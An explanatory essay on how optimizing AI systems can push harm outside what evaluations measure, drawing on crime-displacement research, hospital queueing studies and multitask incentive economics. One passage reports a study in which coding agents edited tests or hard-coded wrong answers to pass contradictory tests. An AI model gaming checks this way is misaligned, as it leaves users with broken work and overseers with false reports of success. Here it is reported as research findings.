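# Harms pushed outside the measured boundary by optimizing AI systems

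## What it means for a harm to move outside the measured boundary

An AI system can improve the result that its owners measure while making things worse for people, tasks or periods that nobody measures. Criminologists have long studied a similar problem, which they call displacement: when police step up patrols on one street, burglars may move to the next one. The next street may instead become safer without extra patrols, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Either can happen around an AI system, and its owners can't tell which from the system's score, because the score covers only the place where they wanted it to help.

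### A hospital with two clinics

Suppose a hospital runs two outpatient clinics, A and B, which share a pool of nurses. Clinic A installs an AI tool that schedules the day's appointments and requests nurses from the pool. The hospital judges the tool only by the share of Clinic A's appointments that start late. Within a few months that share falls, because the tool requests another nurse whenever Clinic A is about to run behind. But those nurses come from Clinic B, where patients begin to wait longer. The monthly report covers only Clinic A, so the managers who read it see a success.

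The booking tool is an *optimizer*, any process that changes a system to raise a score. Training algorithms, AI agents pursuing goals and teams of engineers tuning products are also optimizers. The *measured boundary* encloses the people, tasks, places, times and outcomes that an evaluation records. Here it encloses only Clinic A's patients and whether they went in late.

Clinic B is a *neighbour*, meaning a person, task, place, time or outcome outside the boundary that the system could plausibly affect. If the tool clears this month's calendar by pushing follow-up visits into the next quarter, the next quarter is a neighbour. If doctors keep to time by cutting visits short, the length of a visit is a neighbour too. The word "plausibly" matters because effects can travel a long way. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, note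 that credit scores end up being used in hiring decisions and that risk scores meant for pretrial release can influence plea bargaining. They ask where an evaluation should stop, and warn that one that follows every such effect becomes unmanageable.

A *spillover* is any effect of an intervention on neighbours, good or bad. *Displacement* is the harmful kind, in which the same intervention decreases harm inside the boundary and increases it among neighbours. *Diffusion of benefits* is the beneficial kind, in which neighbours improve although the intervention did not target them. In the same hospital, better booking could easily have let the shared nurses finish at Clinic A on schedule and so reach Clinic B on schedule, which would have benefited Clinic B's patients too.

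The hospital is invented, but real staff shortages link patients in this way. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues, 2024) models health programmes in which a limited staff helps patients as the need arises. Its running example is a Kenyan service whose support workers contact tuberculosis patients who stop confirming that they have taken their medicine. With a fixed number of workers, the programme can enrol more patients without harm up to a point. After that, patients queue for help, each one's treatment delays someone else's, and the programme's average benefit shrinks.

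To learn what the booking tool did, the hospital needs a *control group*, which is a set of comparable units that neither the intervention nor its spillovers reach. These units show what would have happened without the tool. Clinic B is a bad choice, even though it is nearby and doesn't have the tool. If it is losing nurses to Clinic A, it gets worse as Clinic A improves, and the harm to Clinic B makes the tool look better. Diffusion of benefits causes the opposite error. Clarke and Weisburd warn in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* that the untreated areas in many crime studies may have benefited from the measure under study. Comparison with such areas makes a useful measure look weak. A Clinic C in another city, with its own staff and similar patients, would be a much better control.

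The *net effect* is the change inside the boundary plus the change among neighbours, each compared with the control group. It can be good even where displacement occurs. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* gives the example of a project that cuts crime by 100 offences in its target area but displaces 50 elsewhere, for a net reduction of 50. The Center calls displacement "benign" when the harm that moves does less damage than the harm it replaced, and "malign" when the move makes matters worse, for instance by concentrating crime on fewer victims or shifting it onto more vulnerable ones. A plain sum can therefore mislead if, for example, Clinic B treats frailer patients than Clinic A, because an extra hour of waiting at B does more harm than an hour saved at A prevents.

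### A bad measure, displacement and harm that was already there

Suppose a nurse's complaint leads someone to discover long waits at Clinic B while Clinic A has a good score. This does not yet establish displacement, because two other situations look much the same.

With a bad measure, a scheduling tool could hit its target by rebooking every patient who is about to be seen late into a later slot, where she counts as on time. This would reduce the number of late appointments without reducing how long patients actually wait. Liu and colleagues discuss this as Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

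Current AI models provide a clear example. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave coding agents 20 small programming tasks. Each task had a written specification and five automatic tests, but one test contradicted the specification, so no correct program could pass all five. For example, one task asked for a palindrome checker that ignores punctuation, but one of its tests required the program to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". An agent could get a perfect score only by editing the tests or building in the wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol did one or the other in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%, while two Claude models never did.

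The score went up in those attempts and the program got worse. That is bad, but no harm moved outside the measured boundary, because there was no real gain inside it that left people outside worse off. The remedy is different too. Rewording "late appointment" would not bring back Clinic B's nurses, but when the researchers added one sentence stating that the specification takes priority over the tests, the cheating stopped in all 280 further attempts. This suggests that much of the trouble lay in how they had stated the target.

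In displacement, the gain is real. The closest AI parallel to the two clinics comes from US Food and Drug Administration researchers, who studied radiology software that flags scans showing signs of one particular emergency and moves them to the front of the queue. The software does not add a radiologist. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) simulates how this affects the other patients. In the simplest scenario, the software looks for a blocked artery in the brain, while other patients in the same queue have a bleed inside the skull that no software looks for. The simulation puts each patient through two queues at once, one with the software and one in which the radiologist reads scans in order of arrival.

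Patients with a blocked artery waited less and patients with a bleed waited longer, and the more time the artery patients saved, the longer the bleed patients were delayed. Both effects depended heavily on how the hospital set the software. In a moderately busy clinic, the setting that saved artery patients the most time delayed bleed patients by less than about 15 minutes on average. Settings that raised more false alarms saved artery patients less time and increased the delay for bleed patients towards 50 minutes.

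The average saving per artery patient was always larger than the average delay per bleed patient, but the delays could still add up to more time than was saved, because bleeds outnumber blocked arteries by roughly four to one in the assumed mix of scans. These results come from a queueing model, not a working department, but the mechanism requires little more than a busy radiologist and a shared queue.

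A payment scheme that did not involve AI provides evidence from working hospitals. From 2008, hospitals in north-west England earned bonuses for their care of patients with heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia and three kinds of planned surgery. An early evaluation found that mortality among the targeted patients fell by 0.88 percentage points in the first 18 months, though a later one found no long-term effect. In *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives*, Britteon, Kristensen and colleagues (2025) looked instead at patients with 50 other emergency conditions, and compared the change in the north-west with the change in the rest of England.

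Among patients whose doctors had no exposure to the scheme, deaths within 30 days rose by 0.321 percentage points relative to the control regions. But for each additional targeted patient a doctor treated per quarter, deaths among that doctor's other patients fell by 0.008 points, so the two effects cancel for a doctor who treats about 40 targeted patients a quarter. Britteon and colleagues suggest that hospitals diverted resources away from the other patients, while the doctors most involved learned something that helped all their patients. Displacement and diffusion of benefits therefore seem to have occurred in the same hospitals at the same time. The average effect across all non-targeted patients was small and not statistically significant, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would have reported no spillover.

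The remaining possibility is that Clinic B's patients had already been waiting too long for years and nobody had measured it. In that case, the harm is real and somebody should fix it, but switching off the booking tool will not help.

I would be surprising if this were rare with AI, given how little most evaluations record.

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures that computing researchers had proposed for the ethical qualities of AI systems. Of the measures, 57.3% assess the model and 42.6% its output, with some counted under both, and few capture how the parts of a system interact. *CIRCLE* (2026) argues that over-reliance on a chatbot builds up across many conversations, so a check on single outputs will miss it. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) says that organisations deploying AI have little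 information about whether it creates value or only shifts burdens to other parts of the workflow. Anyone who widens the measured boundary for the first time will therefore find harms, but won't be able to tell from that first measurement when they began.

Measuring a harm more thoroughly can make it appear to rise. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of crime policy in Bolivia, separates actual victimisation from reported crime for this reason. If a reform increases trust in the police, more victims may report crimes, so recorded crime can rise while actual crime stays the same. Similarly, if Clinic B introduces a complaints form in the same month that Clinic A gets its tool, complaints will rise whatever happens to waiting times.

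Showing displacement therefore takes several pieces of evidence. Actual waiting times at Clinic A must have fallen, not just the count of late appointments. Clinic B's records must start before the tool arrived and show that its waits have since grown by more than Clinic C's over the same months. Otherwise, a bad flu season could explain the increase. Even then, the cause could be something that affected only Clinic B, such as a doctor's resignation. Staff rotas showing that nurses left Clinic B for Clinic A at the busy hours would help to link the longer waits at Clinic B to the improvement at Clinic A.

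A bad measure and a harmful spillover can also occur together. Liu and colleagues mention rankings that score hospitals on how their treated patients fare. A hospital can raise its score by avoiding high-risk patients, without improving care, so the measure is bad. If the patients it avoids then do worse than they otherwise would have, that harm is also a spillover.

### Why criminology is a useful source

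Criminologists have often had to answer the question about Clinic B, but for streets instead of clinics. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists five ways in which crime can move: to another time, place, target, method or type of offence. That list is a reasonable starting point for working out where an AI system might move harm. Criminologists also have ways of measuring the areas around a target, and field experiments in which police treated some places and left others alone. Diffusion of benefits turns up at least as often as displacement in the research that *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) reviews, so these results give no reason to assume the worst.

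Criminology has only recently been used in AI evaluation, mostly by analogy. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) observes that criminologists have mainly treated AI as a tool for doing research or committing crimes. He urges them to study AI agents as actors, and leaves open whether theories built for humans will fit. Ozer and Nti used such theories to generate hypotheses, without claiming that machines are offenders, but they tested for cheating, not displacement. They predicted that agents would cheat less if told that a human auditor reviews every file change. The effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, which is a reason not to assume that findings about human offenders apply to AI agents.

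Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues from the general behaviour of complex systems that regulation which sorts AI systems by risk often pushes harm into less visible places. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) makes a similar argument about safety training, partly by analogy with the treatment of offenders. Paz's reasoning may be right, but it gives only a hypothesis about where to look for harm. Showing that harm moved there requires a comparison over time against a control.

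The analogy is weakest where it depends on motives. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reserves the word "displacement" for changes offenders make so they can keep offending, and Clinic B has no offender. Its patients wait because a nurse is somewhere else. Explanations based on a criminal's choices, such as the vandal who behaves because he cannot tell which buses have cameras, have no obvious counterpart in a staffing rota. The methods of comparison depend much less on motive. An evaluator can measure waiting at Clinic B before and after the tool arrives, and compare the change with that at Clinic C, without knowing anyone's motives.

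## What crime research found about displacement and diffusion of benefits

On the whole, decades of evaluations support the theory that offenders weigh the effort, risk and likely takings of each crime, so a thief blocked on one street may decide that the next isn't worth the trouble. Many people, including some criminologists, have instead assumed that crime always moves when police block it. This would follow if unemployment or upbringing drove people to steal, because someone who lost one opportunity would look for another. The evidence against this assumption is weaker than the usual summaries suggest, because most of the studies were too small to detect displacement spread thinly over many places.

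### How crime moves, and what makes it move

Suppose police begin evening patrols on a street where a burglar breaks into houses. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for US police, names the five kinds of displacement listed earlier, and each gives the burglar a way to carry on. He could come in the afternoon (temporal displacement) or try the next street (spatial). He could switch from houses to shops (target), go in through back windows that the patrol can't see (tactical), or give up burglary and rob people instead (offence). If police arrest him and a newcomer takes over his street, criminologists call that replacement, not displacement.

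Benefits can spread in the same five ways. For example, a project to prevent shop burglaries may also reduce shoplifting, and night patrols may also reduce crime in the afternoon.

Even when every offence is displaced, the displacement can be benign, meaning that the crime does less harm than before. For example, a street drug market may move from a residential block to somewhere remote. Burglars tend to return to the same few victims, so Guerette argues that a community also gains if the same number of break-ins is spread across more households. Displacement is malign if it increases the harm, as when offenders shift from theft to robbery.

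Clarke and Weisburd, who named the diffusion of benefits in 1994, offered two explanations for it. The first is deterrence, in which offenders hear that police have stepped up their work but don't know where the extra work stops, so they also see danger in places that nobody is watching. The second is discouragement, in which offenders come to believe that the rewards no longer justify the effort, even outside the area the measure covers. Both explanations depend on offenders being badly informed. A burglar who knew the patrol routes would have no reason to avoid the next street, so one would expect this kind of diffusion to fade as offenders learn where the boundary lies.

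Whether crime moves also depends on the offender's motivation, which is Guerette's first predictor. People who steal to pay for drugs need the money whatever the police do, and career criminals will put effort into finding new targets. A casual shoplifter won't travel to a distant supermarket when the local one installs better security. Violence that comes out of anger is also unlikely to move, because the anger is a response to a particular situation and often fades once the situation passes.

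Offenders also prefer places they know from living, working or shopping there, and methods they have used before. Guerette therefore expects displaced crime to occur close to where it started and become less common with distance, a pattern called familiarity decay. The last predictor is nearby opportunity. When a shop known for selling alcohol to teenagers closes, its teenage customers can't just go to the next one, because most shops refuse them and they may not know which ones will sell to them.

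These predictors are plausible, but Guerette warns that researchers have tested little of this theory directly. This matters because familiarity decay is the main reason to look for displaced crime in the next block or two, where most studies looked. If offenders sometimes prefer a richer target half a kilometre away, those studies would have missed the crime displaced there.

People can also easily see displacement where there is none. In Newport News, Virginia, police closed down a street-corner marijuana market, and people claimed that it had moved to another corner. But the other market was much smaller and sold heroin, and none of the former marijuana dealers worked there. The mistake is similar to blaming the booking tool for waits at Clinic B that were already long before the tool arrived.

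### What the reviews counted

The first reviews mostly counted how many studies reported displacement. Eck (1993) reviewed 33 studies and found that 91% reported little or no displacement, while the other three reported a substantial amount. Hesseling (1994) reviewed 55 and found that 40% reported none and the other 60% reported some.

Guerette and Bowers published a much larger count in 2009. They covered 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing a place so that crime there becomes harder, riskier or less rewarding, with better locks, cameras or street closures. Many evaluations checked for several kinds of displacement or several crimes, so the total number of checks was 572. Displacement turned up in 26% of them and diffusion of benefits in 27%. Guerette gives the breakdown by form:

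| Form | Checks | Displacement seen | Diffusion seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactical | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Temporal | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All forms | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Diffusion was more common than displacement only in space, which is hidden by the near tie in the bottom row, the figure people quote. In the other four forms combined, displacement appeared in 84 of 300 checks (28%) and diffusion in 52 (17%). The samples are small, especially for time, where 36% means 11 cases out of 31, and several checks can come from a single project. The split still matters when applying these findings to AI, because the reassuring result covers only physical space, while what borders an AI system's measured task is often another task or a later period.

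A tally like this also doesn't measure the amount of displacement, so a project that moved two burglaries counts the same as one that moved two hundred. Only 13 of the 102 evaluations had enough data to compare the amount of spatial displacement with the gain in the target area, and in those the displacement tended to be smaller than the gain.

Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, set out to measure how large displacement and diffusion were when police focused on small areas. They found 44 suitable studies. Sixteen reported crime counts before and after the intervention for a treated area, a control area and a *catchment*, the nearby area that researchers choose to measure because they expect spillovers there. It is usually a ring around the treated area.

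They measured the effect with an odds ratio. They divided the number of crimes in the treated area before the intervention by the number after it, did the same for the control area, and divided the first result by the second. If burglaries in the treated area fall from 100 to 80 while the control area stays at 100, the ratio is 1.25. A ratio above 1 means crime fell relative to the control area, and a ratio below 1 means it rose.

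Many of the 16 studies reported more than one result, such as for different crimes or catchments, so Bowers and colleagues calculated the average twice. With the most favourable result from each study, the ratio was 1.39 for treated areas and 1.14 for catchments. This means crime was about 28% lower in the treated areas than expected from the control areas, and about 12% lower in the catchments. With the least favourable results, the ratios were 1.15 and 1.04, or about 13% and 4% lower. Both treated-area ratios were statistically significant, but the least favourable ratio for catchments was not, with a 95% interval from 0.95 to 1.13.

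The lower end of that interval, a ratio of 0.95, corresponds to a rise in crime of about 5% in the catchments. If a catchment has two or three times as much crime as the treated area it surrounds, a 5% rise there cancels most or all of the gain from a 13% fall in the treated area. So the pooled result makes large displacement look unlikely on average, but it doesn't rule out an amount that would matter.

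The results also varied with the quality of the study and the type of policing. In the five randomized experiments, the catchment ratio averaged 1.15, with the lower end of the interval just above 1, which is the best evidence for diffusion in the review. In the eight studies where police mainly put more officers on the street, the ratio averaged 1.00, meaning no change nearby. In projects where police analysed a local problem and designed a response to it, or worked closely with residents, it averaged 1.07, which was not significant either.

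Bowers and colleagues found that 39% of the 44 studies reported displacement and 43% reported diffusion. About half had no conclusion about diffusion, mainly because nobody had explicitly looked for it. Evaluators had been worried about displacement, so the literature may undercount good spillovers. It may also undercount bad ones because, as Guerette points out, offenders can move into another police force's territory or switch to crimes that victims rarely report.

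The latest large review, by Braga and colleagues (2019), found similar results. It covered 65 studies of hot spots policing, in which police concentrate on the few places where most crime happens. This policing usually reduces crime there, and nearby places are more likely to benefit than to suffer. But *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* notes that only some of those studies tried to measure spillovers.

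### Experiments in Jersey City and Philadelphia

Most of these evaluators treated displacement as an afterthought, but Weisburd and colleagues made it the main question in *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (2006). Police in Jersey City, New Jersey, cracked down on one area known for street prostitution and another known for drug dealing, but not on the surrounding blocks. Trained observers recorded street activity in thousands of short sessions, so the result did not depend on what victims chose to report. Researchers also talked to offenders. Both the target areas and the surrounding blocks improved, and Guerette adds that general disorder also fell in the surrounding blocks.

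This was probably the most careful search for displacement anyone had made by then. But it covered only two places, and the researchers did not choose either at random for treatment. Street dealing and prostitution may also be unusually hard to move. Dealers defend their corners against outsiders, and in a similar crackdown in London, many of the women had little commitment to the trade and gave it up.

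The Philadelphia foot patrol experiment, which Ratcliffe and colleagues reported in 2011, covered more places and had a fairer comparison. The researchers identified 120 small areas with a lot of violent crime and randomly chose 60 of them for foot patrols over the summer of 2009. They estimated that the patrols prevented 90 violent crimes in the patrolled areas but that 37 of these moved to nearby streets, for a net reduction of 53. They calculated this using the weighted displacement quotient, a ratio that compares the change around a target with the change inside it. A police chief who looked only at the patrolled areas would have correctly concluded that patrols worked but overestimated their benefit, because about two-fifths of the apparent reduction was displaced.

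Ratcliffe and colleagues later ran the crime experiment closest to the subject of AI, the Philadelphia predictive policing experiment (2021). Machine-learning software forecast which squares of the city, about 150 metres across, were most likely to have crime during the next eight-hour shift. The researchers randomly assigned whole police districts to one of four responses: a marked car patrolled the forecast squares, an unmarked car patrolled them, officers only learned where the squares were, or police carried on as usual.

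Forecast squares patrolled by marked cars had 31% less property crime than expected, and 40% less in the eight hours after the shift. The second reduction would count as diffusion of benefits over time. None of the other responses made a meaningful difference. The results were not statistically significant, because squares that small see very few crimes in eight hours, and Ratcliffe and colleagues doubted that the gain was large enough to affect crime across a district. The experiment gives no reason to think that the forecasts displaced crime, but it had little power to detect displacement.

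### Bogotá

The mayor who took office in Bogotá in January 2016 had promised to send more police and better city services to the streets with the most crime. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019), in *Place-based interventions at scale*, worked with the city to carry out this promise as an experiment far larger than any before it. They and the police identified 1,919 street segments (stretches of street between two intersections) that made up 1.4% of the city's streets and accounted for 21% of its reported crime.

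The researchers then randomly assigned 756 streets to receive more police patrols for eight months and 201 to have city contractors repair lights and clear rubbish. 75 streets were in both groups. Patrol time on the streets chosen for more policing rose from about 92 minutes a day to about 169. The police hired no new officers, but they didn't have to take patrols away from other streets, because each patrol area had about 130 streets and at most two of them got extra time. The contractors cleaned only 74 of the 123 streets that needed it, and residents hardly noticed.

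Blattman and colleagues looked for spillovers by using police records to compare every street within 250 metres of a treated one with streets further away. They also surveyed about 24,000 residents to check whether people on treated streets had become more willing to report crimes. Residents had not, so a change in recorded crime probably reflected a change in actual crime.

The gains on the treated streets were modest. Extra patrols reduced reported crime by 13% and extra services by 18%, and neither effect was statistically significant. On the streets nearby, crime rose by an amount that looks like nothing at all, 0.017 crimes per street over eight months for the patrols. That is one additional crime for every 59 streets. But there were 52,095 such streets, and the 2019 paper adds everything up:

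| | Change per street | Streets | Change in total crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra patrols, on treated streets | −0.098 | 756 | −74 |
| Extra services, on treated streets | −0.133 | 201 | −27 |
| Extra patrols, within 250 metres | +0.017 | 52,095 | +872 |
| Extra services, within 250 metres | +0.002 | 21,286 | +42 |
| Net effect | | | +813 |

The best estimate is that the programme raised reported crime in the city by about 800 crimes, or 2%. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 914 to a rise of 1,926. Because that range includes zero, the experiment did not show that the programme increased crime in Bogotá, but it did show that the programme cannot have reduced it by much. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021), the final journal version, concludes that the two interventions together did not reduce the city's crime by more than 2%.

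A good reason not to take the figure of 800 literally is that it implies about nine crimes appeared nearby for each one that disappeared from a treated street. Relocation alone can't explain that ratio, since it moves crimes without adding any. Perhaps some offenders settled for poorer targets and stole more often to make up the difference, but chance is the simpler explanation. Most of the researchers' models of the spillover from patrols gave a rise in nearby crime. One, which counted the treated streets within 250 metres, gave a slight fall, but the estimate was too imprecise to show whether nearby crime rose or fell.

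The total also combines an estimated increase of 990 property crimes across the city with an estimated decrease of 177 violent crimes. The decrease includes about 60 fewer homicides and sexual assaults, which would be a drop of around 5%. None of these changes was statistically significant alone, but the difference between the changes in property and violent crime was significant at the 10% level. Guerette's account of motivation predicts this difference. A thief who wants a phone can steal one a few streets away. The mayor's office estimated that 81% of Bogotá's homicides in 2015 arose from fights, and a fight that a passing patrol prevents may not happen later or elsewhere.

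This makes the net effect partly a matter of judgement. The programme failed if every offence counts equally, but a city that cares far more about a murder than a stolen phone might reasonably keep it, if it believes the estimate for violent crime.

The 75 streets that got both patrols and services did much better than the rest. In *Micro Places*, its summary of the journal article, the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy at George Mason University says reported crime fell there by 45.6%. But these streets happened to have more crime to begin with, and in the 2019 paper the fall was not statistically significant without an adjustment for that difference. Even if the combination works, it may not prevent displacement to neighbouring streets. Blattman and colleagues calculated in 2019 that giving both to every treated street would have prevented 373 crimes on those streets and still left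 the city with 664 more.

### Medellín and Fortaleza

Two other Latin American studies are large enough to compare with the Bogotá study. In *Hot spots policing in a high-crime environment*, Collazos, García and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 384 of 967 high-crime street segments in Medellín to six months of extra patrols. According to Blattman and colleagues, the patrols had little direct effect on crime overall, and the margin of error on the total effect was wide enough to include harmful spillovers. Car theft, however, fell both on the treated streets and nearby. Profitable crimes like car theft are expected to move, so motive evidently doesn't fully explain which crimes do.

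The results from Fortaleza, in north-east Brazil, were more encouraging. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?*, whose review of the field was cited earlier, is mainly a study of 3,423 police roadblocks, known locally as blitzes, in that city in 2012 and 2013. Officers closed off a stretch of road for five or six hours and stopped around 100 vehicles. The researchers divided the city into 2,562 hexagons, each covering a few blocks, and compared each hexagon with itself at the same hour and weekday when there was no blitz. Robberies and murders fell by 35% on average during a blitz.

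In the six hours after the police left, violent crime in the same hexagon rose by 6% to 7%, as if some offenders had waited. Two to three days later it fell below normal by a similar amount, and over four days the increases and decreases roughly cancelled out. The researchers suggest that offenders knew the police wouldn't come straight back but thought they might return in a few days. They found no displacement to other hexagons within 1.5 kilometres, a much wider area than most studies search.

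Commanders did not assign the blitzes at random, but there is reason to trust the comparison because they were targeting traffic offences, tried to be unpredictable and did not chase recent crime. "No displacement" here again means that the estimate was close to zero, with a wide margin of error. For each hour of a blitz, violent crime fell by about 21% in the hexagon where it took place. It also fell slightly, by the central estimate, in each of the 17 or so hexagons within a kilometre. But the upper end of the 95% interval, added up over all 17, is a rise equal to about 15% of one hexagon's crime. If the neighbouring hexagons normally see as much violence as the one with the roadblock, more than half of the violence prevented there could have moved to them.

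### Why the researchers disagree

The Fortaleza arithmetic is a small example of a general problem. Santiago Tobón, who worked on both Colombian experiments, explains it with an invented case in an interview with Méndez Beck in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. Suppose a city has 100 hot spots with ten crimes each, and police treatment eliminates all crime in half of them. An evaluator will see a fall of ten crimes per treated street and report it with great confidence. Now suppose all 500 crimes moved to the 20 streets around each treated hot spot, adding half a crime to each of those 1,000 streets. Normal variation can easily hide a change that small, so the evaluator reports no evidence of displacement, even though the city has as much crime as before.

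Displacement can be total and still be nearly undetectable. The more thinly it spreads, the more streets a study needs to detect it. The median hot spots study had fewer than 30 treated places. The five randomized experiments that Bowers and colleagues pooled had 12, 17, 28, 50 and 60 control areas, and the other 11 studies in the pool had one or two each. The Bogotá study could detect spillovers of about 0.02 standard deviations, which Blattman and colleagues estimate is roughly ten times the power of earlier work, but most of the spillovers it found were just below that threshold.

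Pooling many small studies should help if each one reports its uncertainty accurately, but Blattman and colleagues doubt that they do. In an earlier version of Braga's review, eight of 13 spillover estimates had p-values below 0.001, a precision that the Bogotá study never reached even with 1,919 streets. The original researchers probably treated crimes or neighbouring streets as independent when they rise and fall together. Bowers and colleagues doubled their standard errors to allow for this, but doubling is a rule of thumb. If the true uncertainty is larger still, the average result of the reviews could be right and still be compatible with large spillovers in either direction.

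The studies also measured spillovers over different distances and at different times. Most American experiments used catchments of one or two blocks, or about 100 to 150 metres, and some measured spillovers only after the extra policing had ended, when displaced offenders could already have returned. The Bogotá study measured spillovers up to 500 metres away while the patrols were still running. It found no sign of them beyond 250 metres, which gives some support to the use of small catchments. But its method could not detect thieves who moved to a rich district across town, a limit shared by any method that only measures crime near the treated streets.

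Displacement also depends on the type of crime. People who deal drugs, fight in the street or commit burglary have different reasons to persist, so an average over all of these crimes describes none of them well. The clearest cases of displacement involve crimes with a strong and lasting motive. In Mexico, drug trafficking shifted to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased. In India, drunk drivers took other roads to avoid police checkpoints because they still had to get home. In Newark, New Jersey, foot patrols reduced shootings and serious assaults, but robbery moved to other places and times. A city should therefore expect more displacement than the pooled averages suggest if its crime is mostly theft, and less if it is mostly brawling.

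The usual view holds if displacement is usually partial, and the evidence for this is fairly consistent. Displacement was partial in most of the studies Eck reviewed, in the 13 evaluations where Guerette and Bowers could compare amounts, and in Philadelphia, where 53 of the 90 prevented crimes were not displaced. We would also expect this, because good opportunities for crime are scarce and unevenly spread, so offenders who lose one usually have to accept a worse one, and some give up. Those who persist commit fewer crimes while they look for a new place. The randomized experiments, which are the least open to bias, lean towards diffusion of benefits.

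One objection is that Bogotá is a poor test of hot spots policing as American cities practise it. Many of its 1,919 streets had only moderate crime, averaging about one reported offence a year, which left little to prevent. Blattman and colleagues therefore looked separately at the streets with the most crime. The direct gains there were larger, at around 25%, though still not statistically significant, and the overall pattern was the same.

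The defenders seem right that total displacement is not the normal result, because the catchments in the better studies did not get worse more often than they got better. But "usually partial" describes averages over small studies, most of them too small to detect a rise of one crime per 59 streets. Tobón concludes that it is too soon for a consensus and that the answer probably depends on the city. He expects little displacement where most crimes have no lasting or financial motive, or where the profitable spots are few and cannot move.

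## Why optimizing part of an outcome can move costs to the rest

Harm can move even when nobody avoids an intervention the way a burglar avoids a patrol. If a score covers only part of what matters, and the measured and unmeasured parts share staff, time or money, taking those resources from the unmeasured part is often the easiest way to raise the score. Economists described this problem for employees in 1991, and AI researchers later proved a more severe version for machines. The same mathematics helps explain when the unmeasured part gains instead.

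### Paying teachers for test scores

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over American schools. Reformers wanted to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, expecting that this would make teachers work harder. Critics preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers paid by test scores to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as creative thinking and clear writing. The usual economic model of the time could not represent the critics' worry. It gave each worker a single task, so a bonus could change how hard someone worked but could not lead them to neglect other tasks.

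In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker has several tasks. In the school version, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the test measures, and higher-order thinking, which it doesn't. Two tasks are *substitutes* if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder for the teacher, and *complements* if it makes it easier. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) likens these links to the way different qualities of an AI system's output depend on one another.

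If the test measures effort on basic skills perfectly, and the teacher still does some of both tasks, the best bonus per unit of that effort is:

*B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)*

*B₁* is the value to the school of another unit of effort on basic skills, and *B₂* is the same for higher-order thinking. The fraction is how much effort on higher-order thinking the teacher drops for each extra unit on basic skills. So the bonus should equal the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If the two kinds of work are equally valuable and each extra hour of drilling for the test displaces half an hour of discussion, the bonus should be half of what it would be if only basic skills mattered. If that hour displaces a full hour instead, the bonus should be zero. If the tasks are complements, the fraction is negative, and the school should pay more than the measured work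 alone would justify.

The zero bonus is surprising because the test in that case has no flaws. Making an existing measure more accurate therefore doesn't solve this problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest other remedies, such as giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, or restricting the activities that compete for a worker's time. The hospital from the first section could, for example, give each clinic its own nurses.

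A fixed wage works in their model because they assume that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. It's less clear what the equivalent would be for a system that learns only from a score. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied the multitask lesson to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They argue that someone who sends a robot for coffee thinks of this as one task when it is two: getting the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. Similarly, the designer of a self-driving car can reward it for arriving quickly without crashing, but will struggle to reward it for making room for other drivers.

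### Ten hours and two tasks

Suppose an AI system divides a support team's ten hours a day between new requests (*a* hours) and a backlog of old ones (*b* hours). The true value of the day's work is √*a* + √*b*, so the first hour on a task achieves more than the tenth. The company measures only the new requests, so the score is √*a*.

If the system moves the team from five hours on each task to ten hours on new requests, the score rises by 41% and the true value falls by 29%. Now suppose the team writes down its answers, so that each hour on new requests does as much for the backlog as half an hour spent on the backlog itself. The true value becomes √*a* + √(*b* + 0.5*a*), and the same move raises it:

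| | Hours (*a*/*b*) | Score | Unmeasured part | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link between tasks | 5/5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| | 10/0 | 3.16 | 0 | 3.16 |
| Half of *a* also helps *b* | 5/5 | 2.24 | 2.74 | 4.97 |
| | 10/0 | 3.16 | 2.24 | 5.40 |

The second case is displacement with a good net effect rather than a diffusion of benefits, because the unmeasured part still falls, from 2.74 to 2.24. Each hour that the system moves to new requests takes a full hour from the backlog and gives back the equivalent of half an hour. The backlog would gain only if an hour on new requests helped it more than an hour on the backlog does, which is a demanding condition. The net effect turns positive much sooner, once an hour on new requests helps the backlog as much as about a quarter of an hour spent on it directly.

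The result is different if the extra hours come from somewhere else. Suppose the AI system frees five hours that the team used to spend on paperwork, and the team adds them to new requests while keeping five hours for the backlog. With the helpful link, the unmeasured part rises from 2.74 to 3.16, which is diffusion of benefits. With a harmful link, where hasty answers create half an hour of backlog for every hour spent on new requests, the unmeasured part falls from 1.58 to zero, even though the team still spends five hours on the backlog.

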